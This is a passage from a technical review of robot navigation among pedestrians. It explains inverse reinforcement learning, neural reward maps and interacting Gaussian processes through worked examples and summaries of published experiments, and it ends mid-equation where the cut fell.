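where *c*(*s*, *s*′) is the cost of stepping from *s* to its neighbor *s*′. After enough rounds, *Z*′(*s*) is the sum of e^(−cost) over all routes from *s* to the goal. The forward pass does the same from the starting point and gives *Z*(*s*), the sum over all routes from the start to *s*. The expected number of times a walker makes a particular step is then

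$$
D(s,s') = \frac{Z(s)\; e^{-c(s,s')}\; Z'(s')}{Z'(\text{start})}
$$

Multiplying each *D* by the features of that step and adding everything up gives the expected totals.

We can check this on the example by cutting each path in half. Each half of the straight path has a cost of 2, and each half of the detour has a cost of 1.5. The backward pass gives the midpoint of the straight path a value of e⁻² = 0.135 and the midpoint of the detour a value of e⁻¹·⁵ = 0.223. The starting point gets 0.018 from the straight path and 0.050 from the detour, so the straight path's share is again 0.018 out of 0.068, or 27 percent. The backward pass saves computation when forks follow one another. Ten such forks in a row make 1,024 paths, but the backward pass handles each fork only once.

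The computer still has to repeat both passes every time it adjusts the weights. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation* (2021) lists computing time among the practical obstacles to IRL, along with the amount and variety of demonstrations it needs.

### Different weights, same behavior

Maximum entropy determines the probabilities, but several sets of weights can produce the same probabilities. In the example, the model predicts that 90 percent of people will walk around the crowd whenever the crowding weight exceeds the distance weight by about 1.1. Because the detour adds two meters and removes two people, raising both weights by the same amount adds the same penalty to both paths and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

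The differences show up in another building. Suppose the detour there is 8 meters long and everything else is the same:

| Weight per meter | Weight per person | Extra meters worth walking to avoid one person | Share taking the 6 m detour | Share taking the 8 m detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 90% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 90% | 77% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 90% | 14% |

With weights of 0.5 and 1.6, avoiding two people is worth 6.4 extra meters, and the longer detour adds only four, so most pedestrians take it. With weights of 2 and 3.1, avoiding them is worth only 3.1 meters, so most pedestrians push through the crowd. Both pairs of weights fit the recording from the first building equally well, as do all the others on the line through them. The learning procedure reached 0.2 and 1.3 only because it started from 0.5 and 1, and from another starting point it would have stopped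 elsewhere on that line.

Defenders of IRL reply that if people's costs are weighted sums of these features, a model that matches their feature totals also matches their total cost, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart's group present this as a guarantee, and it makes the ambiguity in the weights harmless in the places where the data were collected. But it does not cover a new building with a different layout, and the main reason for learning the cost was to use it in new buildings.

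More varied data is the best remedy. If researchers also recorded the second building and 77 percent of pedestrians took the 8-meter detour, only 0.5 and 1.6 would fit the data from both places. The Pittsburgh taxi data had this kind of variety, with about 13,000 trips to different destinations.

Another remedy is to add assumptions by hand. Shen and colleagues fixed the cost of walking into an obstacle and set a minimum cost for roads, in case their tracks were too few to show that people avoid roads. A more automatic method is to penalize large weights. In the example, if weights can't be negative, a slight penalty would push the distance weight to zero and leave a crowding weight of about 1.1. This answer is unique but not sensible, because the model would predict 90 percent detours however long the detour was.

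### Predicting people to stay out of their way

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the method to pedestrians instead of taxis. They learned a cost function over features of the environment from recorded movement and used it to predict where a person would walk. The robot planned a path that balanced its own travel time against disruption to pedestrians. The forward/backward algorithm suits this task because it gives the expected number of visits to each cell, so a planner can penalize the robot more for crossing cells that someone is expected to enter soon.

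The learned cost was expected to work after physical changes to the environment, and in entirely different environments. Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) describes a pedestrian model based on weeks of indoor movement. In *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (2009), Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues tested a related method on people in an office. Offices suit the approach because most people there have a specific destination, such as a desk or a door.

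The forecast depends on knowing the destination, which the robot has to infer from the first part of the walk. For each possible goal, it calculates how probable the steps so far would be if the person were going there, and raises or lowers the goal's probability accordingly. Shen and colleagues found that this can fail badly when a cost map assigns one value to all sidewalk and another to all road. The lowest-cost paths are then straight lines that bend only where the surface changes, but real people walk in curves. Someone on a gentle curve toward one goal may start out exactly on the ideal line to another, and the model then assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong goal. To address this, the researchers let the cost of a spot depend on the surfaces within one and three meters of it, and penalized abrupt turns. They still picked the possible goals at each intersection by hand, so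 a new site needs some preparation.

Kim and Pineau object to learned motion predictors, including those based on IRL, because people in a new place may move differently from those in the training data. This is a fair worry, but it also applies to their own planner, since they expect its cost function to carry over only to environments with similar pedestrian patterns.

### Steering as a person would

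The earliest of these steering experiments was run in simulation. In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, Henry, Vollmer and colleagues wanted a robot to move with the flow of a crowd, as people do in a shopping mall. Their features were the distance walked, the density of people in a cell, and the speed and direction of those people relative to the walker.

Crowds shift while a person is walking, and nobody can see the whole building, so the researchers changed the basic method. They assumed that a walker updates the nearby crowd information at every time step, plans with it, and follows the plan for a few steps. The learning procedure compares expected and observed totals over those few steps only. For areas out of view, a statistical model starts with the typical density and flow and adjusts them using what the robot can see nearby.

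The learned weights favored moving with the flow and penalized moving in any other direction. In one test, three streams of simulated people filled a walkway, and the middle one walked straight toward the robot. The shortest path ran against that stream, but the robot joined a neighboring stream going its way, although its training had not included this scenario. Over six runs, the robot's path was on average 0.9 from a simulated human's path, compared with 1.4 for the shortest path (the paper gives no units). The largest distances were 2.3 for the robot's path and 3.3 for the shortest path.

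Those numbers are stronger evidence for the learning procedure than for IRL's assumption that people choose their paths by minimizing a cost. The simulated people do choose this way, so the test can't show whether real people do. The shortest path is also an easy baseline to beat in a crowd.

In *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues used pedestrian recordings from the HOTEL and ETH scenes of ETH/UCY to learn a cost function based on the distance, direction and heading of the nearest person. In the recordings, that person was sometimes only half a meter away, well inside Hall's personal zone, but usually at the walker's side. They also wrote a cost function by hand from Hall's zones and ran it through the same planner. At each moment, they compared the speed and turn the planner would choose under each cost function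 with what the pedestrian did.

The learned cost had lower speed errors than the hand-written one in all six comparisons, at 0.26 to 0.33 m/s against 0.27 to 0.37. The difference is small compared with the variation between moments, which was about 0.2 m/s, and an error of 0.3 m/s is more than a fifth of normal walking speed. A cost learned at the ETH building transferred well to the HOTEL sidewalk, where it did about as well as one learned there, with both errors around 0.24 m/s. Ramón-Vigo's group caution that the two scenes are quite similar, so this is a mild test of whether a learned cost works in a new place.

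They also tried adding up the learned cost over everyone nearby instead of counting only the closest person, but this made little difference and sometimes made things worse. Walking among several people is apparently more than a sum of encounters with each, which is one reason some researchers apply IRL to several people at once.

Kim and Pineau ran their method on a real robotic wheelchair in busy hallways. Their demonstrations came from a person driving the wheelchair with a joystick rather than from walkers, so the people in the data were already reacting to a wheelchair and the movements were ones it could make. Seventeen drives of one to three minutes, mostly in an open lab, were enough. The features are yes-or-no labels for each patch of floor in front of the chair, covering crowd density (high, medium or low), speed, the risk that people are moving into the patch, and distance to the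 goal.

The learned weights are 1.0 for high density, −1.2 for low density, 1.7 for people moving into a patch from next to it, and −2.3 for people moving out. Lower totals are better. Consider two patches equally far from the goal, so that distance adds 0.3 to each. One is crowded, but the people are leaving, so its total is 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −1.0. The other is almost empty, but someone is about to enter it, so its total is −1.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 0.8. The wheelchair therefore heads for the spot a crossing pedestrian is just leaving, and passes behind them.

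They repeated each test ten times with the learned cost, with a human driver and with the dynamic window approach, which treats people as obstacles. This table gives the average distance to the nearest pedestrian at the closest moment, in meters from center to center:

| Situation | Human driver | Dynamic window | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person approaching head-on | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.62 |
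| One person crossing | 1.49 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Several people approaching | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| Busy university hallway | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.06 |

When a pedestrian crossed, the dynamic window planner swerved into the person's path and had to stop repeatedly. It took 13.2 seconds to reach the goal, while the human and the planner using the learned cost function each took 11.6 seconds.

The learned planner was tested in a new hallway without retraining. A person in the wheelchair could take over at any time, and did so for 18 percent of the commands with the learned cost and 68 percent with the dynamic window planner. Most interventions with the learned cost happened because the camera covered only 57 degrees in front of the chair. Separate software also stopped the wheelchair when anything came within about a meter, so safety did not depend on the learned cost.

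This is the strongest evidence here that a learned cost can guide a real robot in an unfamiliar place. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from learning. The dynamic window planner had no information about which way people were moving, and Kim and Pineau did not test a planner that used the same twelve labels with hand-chosen weights. The advantage was much smaller in the comparison by Ramón-Vigo's group, where only the cost differed.

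### Choosing the features

IRL can only explain behavior in terms of the features it has. If we leave crowding out of the two-path example, distance is the only feature. Ninety percent of people still take the longer path, so the only weight that fits is about −1.1 per meter, which implies that people prefer to walk farther. The model then predicts that 99 percent of people will take an 8-meter detour, even though the procedure was carried out correctly.

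A feature that barely varies in the data causes a similar problem. Kim and Pineau's learning procedure, which penalized unnecessary weights, gave pedestrian speed a weight of zero. They suggest this is because people in a crowd walk at about the same speed, so speed carried little information. In a hallway where some people run, the wheelchair would still ignore their speed.

Each of these groups chose its own features, from surface types at intersections to the heading of the nearest person, so it is hard to tell whether a good result comes from the learning method or the features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014) criticized researchers for typically picking features ad hoc, without checking how the alternatives would affect the robot. They built software to vary the method and features separately and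 ran two IRL methods with several feature sets in large simulations, scoring the robot on objective and subjective measures. Simulation allows a controlled comparison, but its designers decide in advance what the simulated pedestrians respond to. Learning what real pedestrians respond to requires recordings of them, which neural reward maps use to learn both the features and their weights.

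## Reward maps produced by neural networks

With hand-chosen features, the reward that IRL learns can depend only on what the designer thought to include. A neural network can instead take an overhead image of the scene, the recent tracks of the robot and the people, and the robot's goal, and return a reward for every cell of the floor. This method, deep maximum-entropy IRL, still assumes that a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward, but the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features.

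A reward computed as a weighted sum of features adds one penalty for a person who is close and another for a person who is approaching, so it doesn't capture how the two interact. Someone half a meter away is hardly a problem when walking alongside the robot but a serious one when coming head-on. With a weighted sum, an engineer has to notice this and write a feature for it, whereas a neural network can learn it from examples. *Watch This* (2016) trained such a network for path planning in urban environments, with parallel streams that process the surroundings at several scales.

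The learning signal is the difference between demonstrated and expected visits to each cell:

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}
$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *r_θ(s)* is the reward of cell *s*, μ_D(*s*) is how often the demonstrators visited it, and 𝔼[μ(*s*)] is the visit frequency predicted from the current map. In the earlier two-path example, the model at first predicted that 27 percent of people would walk straight through the crowd, but only 10 percent did. A cell on the straight path therefore gets a signal of 0.10 − 0.27 = −0.17, and a cell on the detour gets +0.17. Training changes the parameters to lower the first reward and raise the second. Because the same parameters compute every cell's reward, the rewards of similar-looking cells elsewhere change too, so both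 correct and mistaken adjustments can carry over from one corridor to another.

### From map to path

To find a path, the robot runs the backward pass described earlier, using the network's rewards in place of the weighted sum. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) does this with the logarithm of each cell's value, written *V*. The probability of stepping from cell *s* to its neighbor *s′* is then

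$$
P(s \to s') = e^{\,r(s) + V(s') - V(s)}
$$

and following likely steps produces a path.

Some robots use a simpler method. The sidewalk robot in Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), *CREStE*, compares 31 arcs it could drive by adding up the cost at 30 points along each, plus a smaller term for distance to the next waypoint. A local controller then turns the chosen path into wheel commands and, in some systems, also handles collision avoidance.

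### Pedestrians in a mall

*Learning How Pedestrians Navigate* (Fahad, Chen and Guo, 2018) applied deep IRL to recordings from a mall in Osaka, where 49 range sensors had tracked about 3.25 million people over 92 days. It replaced the weighted sum with a neural network but kept hand-made features. These recorded whether anyone was in each of ten bins within five meters of a walker, and how those people were moving. Other features covered crowd density and distance to the goal. Training on 10 million single steps took about 20 hours.

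On 1,500 complete walks averaging 16 meters, the model's ADE was 0.40 meters and its FDE was 0.81 meters. On walks cut to 4.8 seconds, its ADE was 0.12 meters, compared with an average of 0.27 meters for Social LSTM on other recordings. Because the data differ, Fahad and colleagues do not claim that their model is more accurate. A more basic problem with the comparison is that their model received each person's destination and number of steps, which a robot would not know. The simulated walkers reproduced some behavior that nobody had programmed, such as a group splitting to let two oncoming people through and then rejoining. The researchers left tests on a robot for future work.

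*Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) cut training time from 28.4 hours to 7.2 by reusing stored simulated walks instead of generating new ones after every change to the reward. Baghi and Dudek tested the method by replacing one person at a time in the UCY recordings with a simulated robot. The robot entered other people's personal space less often than the real walkers had, possibly because many real walkers were in groups. The recorded people could not react to the robot, so this test shows only that it kept clear of people who ignored it.

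### Waiting at a doorway

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-made features with images. In its simulated scene, a robot and a person approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The person never gives way, so the robot has to find a good place to wait. That place depends on the room and on where the person is heading, which makes it hard to write as a rule.

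The input is a grid of 60 by 60 cells covering 6 by 6 meters around the door. It has eight layers: three for the colors of an overhead image, two for the past tracks of the robot and the person, two for the person's speed and heading, and one for the robot's goal. Training compares the next ten steps of the demonstrated path with ten steps sampled from the current reward map.

The researchers had only 15 demonstration data points, from seven combinations of start and goal positions. These left much of the floor unvisited, so the researchers added paths from six random starting points near the robot's own. They also had to teach the robot to wait. A path on a grid doesn't record time, so a robot that pauses leaves the same path as one that doesn't. Where the demonstrator had stopped for at least three seconds, the researchers added the stopping place to the nearby training paths.

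The random starts caused a new problem. Neighboring cells could end up with very different rewards, and the robot could get stuck on an isolated high one. The researchers therefore added a smoothing loss, which penalizes differences between each cell *p* and its neighbors *q*:

$$
\sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} (r_p - r_q)^2\, e^{-\lVert p-q\rVert^2/2\sigma_s^2}\, e^{-(r_p - r_q)^2/2\sigma_c^2}
$$

The first exponential gives nearer neighbors more weight. The second makes the penalty fade when the difference is large. Ignoring the distance weight, the penalty is about 0.61σ_c² for a difference of σ_c, but only 0.005σ_c² for a difference four times as large. The loss therefore flattens small bumps and preserves sharp edges, such as the boundary of a wall. It would also preserve a false peak that is tall enough.

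While the robot is running, the network produces a new map every 0.2 seconds. The robot derives a path from the map, and ORCA follows the path while avoiding the person. Kathuria and colleagues tested this on 13 unseen combinations of start and goal positions, with five runs each. One comparison robot used ORCA to follow the shortest path. Another did the same, but if it and the person had both barely moved for ten seconds, it returned to its starting point to let the person through.

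| Robot | Success | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA, shortest path | 3 of 13 episodes | Deadlock at the door |
| ORCA, backing off | About 82% | Starting point was in the person's way |
| Reward map, no smoothing | About 82% | Stuck on a false peak or in an unfamiliar position |
| Reward map, with smoothing | About 92% | Some unfamiliar positions |

All four robots used ORCA, so the gain over plain ORCA comes from the path. Smoothing accounts for a smaller gain, about seven runs out of 65. The robot that backed off took about 30 seconds longer than the ones using reward maps, and it delayed the person by about 20 seconds. Part of that delay comes from its rule, which waits ten seconds before it reacts. A rule that sent the robot to a clear spot beside the door might remove much of the difference, but the researchers did not test one.

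The evidence covers one simulated person in one scene, and the test used the same doorway as the training. It therefore doesn't show whether the network could find a waiting place in another building, which was the original reason for learning rewards. The robot also had an overhead image, and a real robot would need a ceiling camera or a good map to get one. Because ORCA handled collision avoidance, the results provide little evidence about whether the reward map would be safe without it.

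### Reward maps on real sidewalks

Zhang's group tested reward maps outdoors on a small wheeled robot in parks, shopping areas and residential neighborhoods. They had only three hours of demonstrations, so they trained the robot's vision model to imitate large image models trained on internet pictures. This helps the robot represent objects that never appeared in its own data.

Their main addition was to show the robot what it should not do. After a first round of training, they looked for places where the robot's path departed from the demonstrated one. The software generated alternative paths there, and an operator marked the unacceptable ones, such as a path that left the sidewalk. The learning signal for each cell then became

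$$
\mu_D(s) - \big[\alpha\,\mu_{\text{bad}}(s) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big]
$$

where μ_bad counts visits on the marked paths and α sets how much they matter. The marked paths cut the number of times an operator had to intervene by about 70 percent compared with the same system without them. On a 1.9-kilometer route that was not in the training data, the robot needed one intervention, while the strongest rival needed 48. Most of the shorter routes had only two runs per method, but the gap on the long route is too large to put down to chance alone.

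### False peaks where nobody has walked

The learning signal is zero in any cell that neither the demonstrators nor the model's predicted walkers enter, so training does not correct the reward there. If a false peak in the reward lies within reach during training, predicted paths will go to it, expected visits will exceed demonstrated ones, and its reward will fall. If no predicted path comes near the peak, it remains, and the robot may find it on its first trip from a new starting point.

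*Spatiotemporal Costmap Inference for MPC via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on driving, pushes the values of unvisited cells toward zero. Kathuria's group consider this suitable for highways, which have little fixed scenery to learn. Indoors, they instead added paths and smoothed the map, but their success rate shows that some false peaks or blind spots remained. Zhang's marked paths are more precise because they provide a signal in specific cells that the robot should avoid. However, a person has to judge the paths and can mark only the alternatives that the software generates.

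### Poor demonstrations learned as norms

IRL treats demonstrations as evidence of what people want. If an operator often cuts in front of pedestrians, the network will learn to reward cutting in. Xu, Chakhachiro and colleagues (2022), in *SoLo T-DIRL*, dealt with this by ranking the demonstrations. They counted how often people near the robot suddenly changed speed or direction, divided by the length of the robot's path. A lower score means a less disruptive drive. For each pair of drives, they added the loss

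$$
-\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{better}}}}{e^{r_{\text{better}}} + e^{r_{\text{worse}}}}
$$

If the map gives the better drive a total reward of 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are reversed, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the map toward giving the better drive the higher reward.

In simulation, the robot caused 0.25 sudden changes per meter with ranking and 0.30 without it, while the human operator it learned from caused 0.27. With ranking, the robot could therefore do slightly better than the operator. However, the same score was used for both training and testing, and a robot could lower it by staying away from people. The ranked version put pairs of drives in the right order 61 percent of the time, modestly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The unranked version did so 39 percent of the time, so it rated the more disruptive drive as better more often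 than not.

The map in these tests was also coarse, with nine cells of one square meter each. Performance was worse on a real robot in a tight indoor space than in simulation, partly because the estimated positions of people jumped around.

Ranking demonstrations brings back some of the hand design that IRL was supposed to remove, because somebody has to choose how to score them. Kathuria's group did not rank their demonstrations, and they acknowledge that their method depends on good ones. They suggest that a model trained on images and language could do the ranking. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) bases the reward on personal space instead, so a bad demonstration can't distort it, but the robot can't learn any courtesy its designers left out.

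### Maps that go out of date

A reward map describes one moment. If it assigns a high reward to the empty floor beside a woman who is about to step there, the robot may plan a path into her. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system uses only the current observation, which makes it weak at negotiating with pedestrians. The 70 percent improvement is therefore better evidence that the system can stay on sidewalks than that it can move through crowds.

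The simplest remedy is to recompute the map often. Fahad's group recomputed it after every step and called the result a good approximation. At the doorway, a person walking at 1.34 m/s covers about 27 centimeters between maps, or nearly three cells. This is tolerable if ORCA handles collision avoidance over the last meter.

Another remedy is to include forecasts in the map. Xu's group used paths predicted by Social LSTM as one of their features. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), which builds its cost map without IRL, predicts 20 possible paths for each person over 2.4 seconds and adds cost along those paths. The weights fall from 0.8 for the earliest positions to 0.1 for the latest. But a single map still merges different times, so a cell that someone will cross in two seconds carries a cost even if the robot would have left it by then.

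Separate maps for each moment solve this, since the planner can check the robot's position one second from now against the map for that moment. The 2022 highway system uses such maps, but its network has to predict a whole sequence of them, and pedestrians can turn or stop much more abruptly than cars on a highway.

### No built-in measure of doubt

A reward map gives each cell one number, regardless of how many training examples support it. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same driving data could converge to meaningfully different maps, so they trained 16 networks and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty.

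If twelve of the networks give a cell a cost of 1 and four give it 8, the average is 2.75, but the average of the worst quarter is 8. A robot that plans with the worst quarter will go around the cell. An operator can make the robot less cautious by averaging over more of the predictions. On a 1.6-kilometer off-road course, the learned maps led to 57 percent fewer interventions than a map that marked only obstacles. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of measuring uncertainty, because the obstacle map was not learned.

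In the same experiments, most of the improvement over the obstacle map came from learning the costs, and very little came from using a network. When each ensemble's average was used, the best network's paths deviated from the human driver's by 1.79, compared with 1.85 for a weighted sum of the same features and 3.22 for the obstacle map. Networks may help more when the input is an image, as at the doorway, but Kathuria's group did not compare theirs with a weighted sum.

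*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) estimates the uncertainty in the reward for each type of terrain and has the robot avoid uncertain terrain. The uncertainty is larger for terrain that demonstrators rarely visited. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained one network both to estimate costs with uncertainty and to fill in parts of the map that the sensors cannot detect. In off-road hardware tests, combining the two led to 80 percent fewer navigation errors and 5 percent higher speed.

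These results come from terrain navigation, where unfamiliar ground is usually worth avoiding. In a crowd, unfamiliar arrangements of people are common, and a robot that avoided all of them might freeze. Disagreement between the networks also fails to reveal errors they all share, such as a bad habit in the demonstrations. *G2-Nav* (2026), whose cost map does not come from IRL, adds a safeguard that does not depend on the network's confidence. If the laser scanner detects something in the robot's immediate path that matches no known object, the software adds a high penalty there and the robot reacts at once.

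## Predicting pedestrians and robot together

People in a busy hallway make room for one another, and many gaps open only because somebody is walking toward them. A robot that first forecasts everyone's path and then looks for a way through will miss those gaps. Joint prediction treats the robot as another pedestrian, and the robot follows the path the model forecasts for it.

### The freezing robot problem

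Trautman (2013) describes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* how separate forecasts cause the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a way through usually exists.

Suppose a man walks toward a robot down the middle of a corridor four meters wide. The standard deviation of the robot's forecast of his position grows by 0.3 meters for each second it predicts ahead, because uncertainty about his speed or direction accumulates without new measurements. After four seconds it is 1.2 meters. A circle with a radius of two standard deviations around the predicted position, which should contain him about 86 percent of the time, is 4.8 meters wide. If the planner must keep the robot out of that circle, it has no path past him, although he takes up only half a meter of floor.

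A planner that weighs probabilities also has this trouble as the crowd grows. Suppose the robot passes with its center 40 centimeters from the wall, and touches the man if their centers come within half a meter. The chance of contact is about 15 percent. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a collision and 5 for slowing down, the robot slows down. With four such people, the chance of touching at least one is nearly one half.

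Some researchers tried to prevent freezing by modeling each pedestrian's motion more accurately. Others held the uncertainty at a fixed low level, reasoning that the robot will soon measure again. Trautman accepts that this works in sparse crowds, but argues that in dense ones the robot freezes even with a perfect separate forecast for each pedestrian. Suppose four people walk abreast down a corridor, their centers one meter apart, and the robot knows exactly where each will be. If their bodies are half a meter wide, so are the gaps between them. A robot half a meter wide would brush people on both sides, so the planner finds no path. The four would probably move sideways for an oncoming walker, but the separate forecasts don't account for that.

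A robot with this problem may be dangerous even if it keeps moving. In one of Trautman's examples, a robot in a cafeteria planned as if no one would react to it, took a long detour to avoid people, and hit a wall. The people in the same recording were walking between one another.

Other researchers try to prevent freezing without relying on cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) has the robot identify pedestrians likely to block it, draw a zone around their predicted positions, and turn by the smallest angle that avoids the zone. This cut freezing by more than 80 percent compared with earlier methods in difficult indoor scenarios. The robot needs free floor to turn into, and Sathyamoorthy's group concede that above a certain density it is hard to avoid freezing completely unless people cooperate. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about moderately dense crowds,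 of up to about one person per square meter.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman's own answer starts from a separate forecast for each walker, in the form of a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over whole curves, here a person's position over time. A function called the kernel, *k*(*t*, *t*′), sets how closely the positions at two times are related, and so how straight and smooth the paths are. Trautman's kernel combines a part for straight walking, a part for gentle curves and a part for sensor noise, with four parameters learned from recorded tracks. Given measurements *z*, the predicted position at time *t*′ and its variance are

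$$
m(t') = \Sigma_{t'}^\top(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} z, \qquad
v(t') = k(t',t') - \Sigma_{t'}^\top(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\Sigma_{t'}
$$

where Σ holds the kernel values between the measurement times, Σ_t′ those between the measurement times and *t*′, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

The simplest useful kernel is *k*(*t*, *t*′) = *t t*′, which describes someone who leaves a known spot at a steady but unknown speed. Suppose the robot measures the man's position once, after one second, and finds him one meter along, with a noise variance of 0.1 m². The formulas give a predicted position of 0.91*t*′ and a variance of 0.091*t*′². The standard deviation therefore grows by 0.3 meters for each second since he set off, as in the corridor.

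The robot can treat the man's destination as one more measurement, at the end of his path. If this measurement gives his position after four seconds with the same noise as the others, the standard deviation of his predicted position at that time drops from 1.2 to 0.3 meters.

Interacting Gaussian processes multiply these separate distributions together, along with a term ψ that makes close approaches unlikely:

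$$
p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi\;\prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z^i), \qquad
\psi = \prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-|f^i(\tau)-f^j(\tau)|/2h^2}\right)
$$

Here *f^R* is the robot's path, and the other *f*s are the people's paths. The products run over each agent (the robot and every person), each pair of agents, and each moment τ. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect, and *h* sets the safety margin. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

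This example covers only the moment when the robot and the man would meet head-on, with α = 0.99 and *h* = 0.5. Each can go straight or move half a meter to its own right. When each is predicted separately, the robot has a 70 percent probability of going straight and the man has a 60 percent probability. The closeness term is 0.01 if they are in the same spot, 0.64 if they are half a meter apart and 0.87 if they are a meter apart.

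| Robot | Man | Separate forecasts | Closeness term | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 42% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Straight | Moves right | 28% | 0.64 | 44% |
| Moves right | Straight | 18% | 0.64 | 29% |
| Moves right | Moves right | 12% | 0.87 | 26% |

The robot takes the most probable combination of paths, carries out the first step of its own, measures again and repeats. The forecast of its own path is the plan, so it doesn't need a separate planner. Here it drives straight on and expects the man to move. If the robot goes straight, the joint forecast gives the man only a 2 percent chance of also going straight, compared with 60 percent in his separate forecast. The 2 percent may be right if he has noticed the robot, but it is far too low if he is looking at his phone.

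The basic version assumes that each person has one destination and that the robot knows when the person will arrive. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) adds a version with several goals, because cafeteria customers wander from the pizza counter to the soda fountain. The researchers found the places where people lingered, then learned how often people went from one to another and how long it took. Each person's forecast is a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each sampled sequence of stops. The software samples a path for every walker from these mixtures, weights each combination of paths by the closeness term, and repeats this many times to find a probable outcome.

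### The cafeteria trial

Trautman and colleagues tested the method at lunchtime in a university cafeteria, where between five and thirty people were usually present. The robot had to cross six meters of a 20-square-meter area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. The reactive planner limited the robot to 0.3 m/s, less than a quarter of normal walking pace. Over about three months, the researchers attempted around 800 runs and completed 488.

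The experiment compared two joint planners, one of which allowed for several possible goals per pedestrian, with a planner that predicted pedestrians separately from the robot. The separate planner used the same several-goal forecasts as the more advanced joint planner, so those two differed mainly in whether they accounted for people reacting to the robot. The experiment also included a simple reactive planner based on the dynamic window approach and six people who took turns driving the robot by remote control.

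A run counted as unsafe if the operator had to make an emergency stop. Operators were to stop the robot when it came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. An unsafe run therefore meant that an operator judged a collision was coming, not necessarily that anyone was hit.

The separate planner was unsafe in 63 percent of its runs, the basic joint planner in 28 percent and the joint planner with several goals in 19 percent. These totals overstate the difference, because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. The basic joint planner made 32 of its 89 runs at the lowest densities, where no planner had an unsafe run, while the separate planner made only 11 of its 126 runs there. The last column uses the published counts for each density to estimate how often each planner would have been unsafe with the separate planner's mix of densities.

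| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe | Share unsafe, same mix of densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions, several goals | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint, basic | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint, several goals | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |

After the correction, the best joint planner is about twice as safe as the separate one, instead of more than three times. The correction is rough because the joint planners made few runs in the densest crowds, but the ranking stays the same. Even the basic joint planner, which did not use the cafeteria's typical destinations, did better than the separate planner that used them. In these crowds, accounting for people's reactions helped more than better predicting where each person was going.

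Trautman and colleagues attribute most of the separate planner's failures to the freezing robot problem. That planner tried to move the robot slowly along the walls, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do so safely. The joint planners moved the robot into the crowd, and people made room for it.

The reactive planner was always safe because it stopped whenever it found no safe speed, but it could not make progress above 0.55 people per square meter. It could only drive straight toward the goal, so a reactive planner that could also steer might have done better. The human drivers were always safe and did better than every planner at every density, though the joint planner with several goals was nearly as quick at most densities. All the planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square meter. The conference paper describes the joint planner as comparable to human drivers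 near one person per square meter, but the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives 0.8.

The researchers acknowledge that the operator, who had to stay within a few meters of the robot, probably influenced the crowd. Signs at the doors also warned people about the robot. The robot's position data came from overhead cameras, but the software passed on the positions of only the five people most likely to collide with it, to imitate what onboard sensors might provide. The researchers don't explain what happened in the roughly 300 runs that were not completed.

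The robot's appearance mattered too. The first version, with a laptop on top and a camera at about waist height, was nearly invisible to customers when there were more than 0.3 people per square meter. The researchers then built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. People can't make room for a robot they haven't noticed, so the results may not carry over to a low delivery robot.

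### One cost for everyone

The closeness term in Trautman's method is written by hand. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues learn an equivalent term from recordings of people avoiding one another. They use maximum-entropy IRL, in which a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, but apply it to everyone's paths at once. The cost of a combination of paths depends on travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to walls and other people.

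Their model separates two kinds of variation. When two people meet, they may pass on the left or on the right, and on either side their exact paths vary from one encounter to the next. The model writes the probability of a combination of paths *x* as

$$
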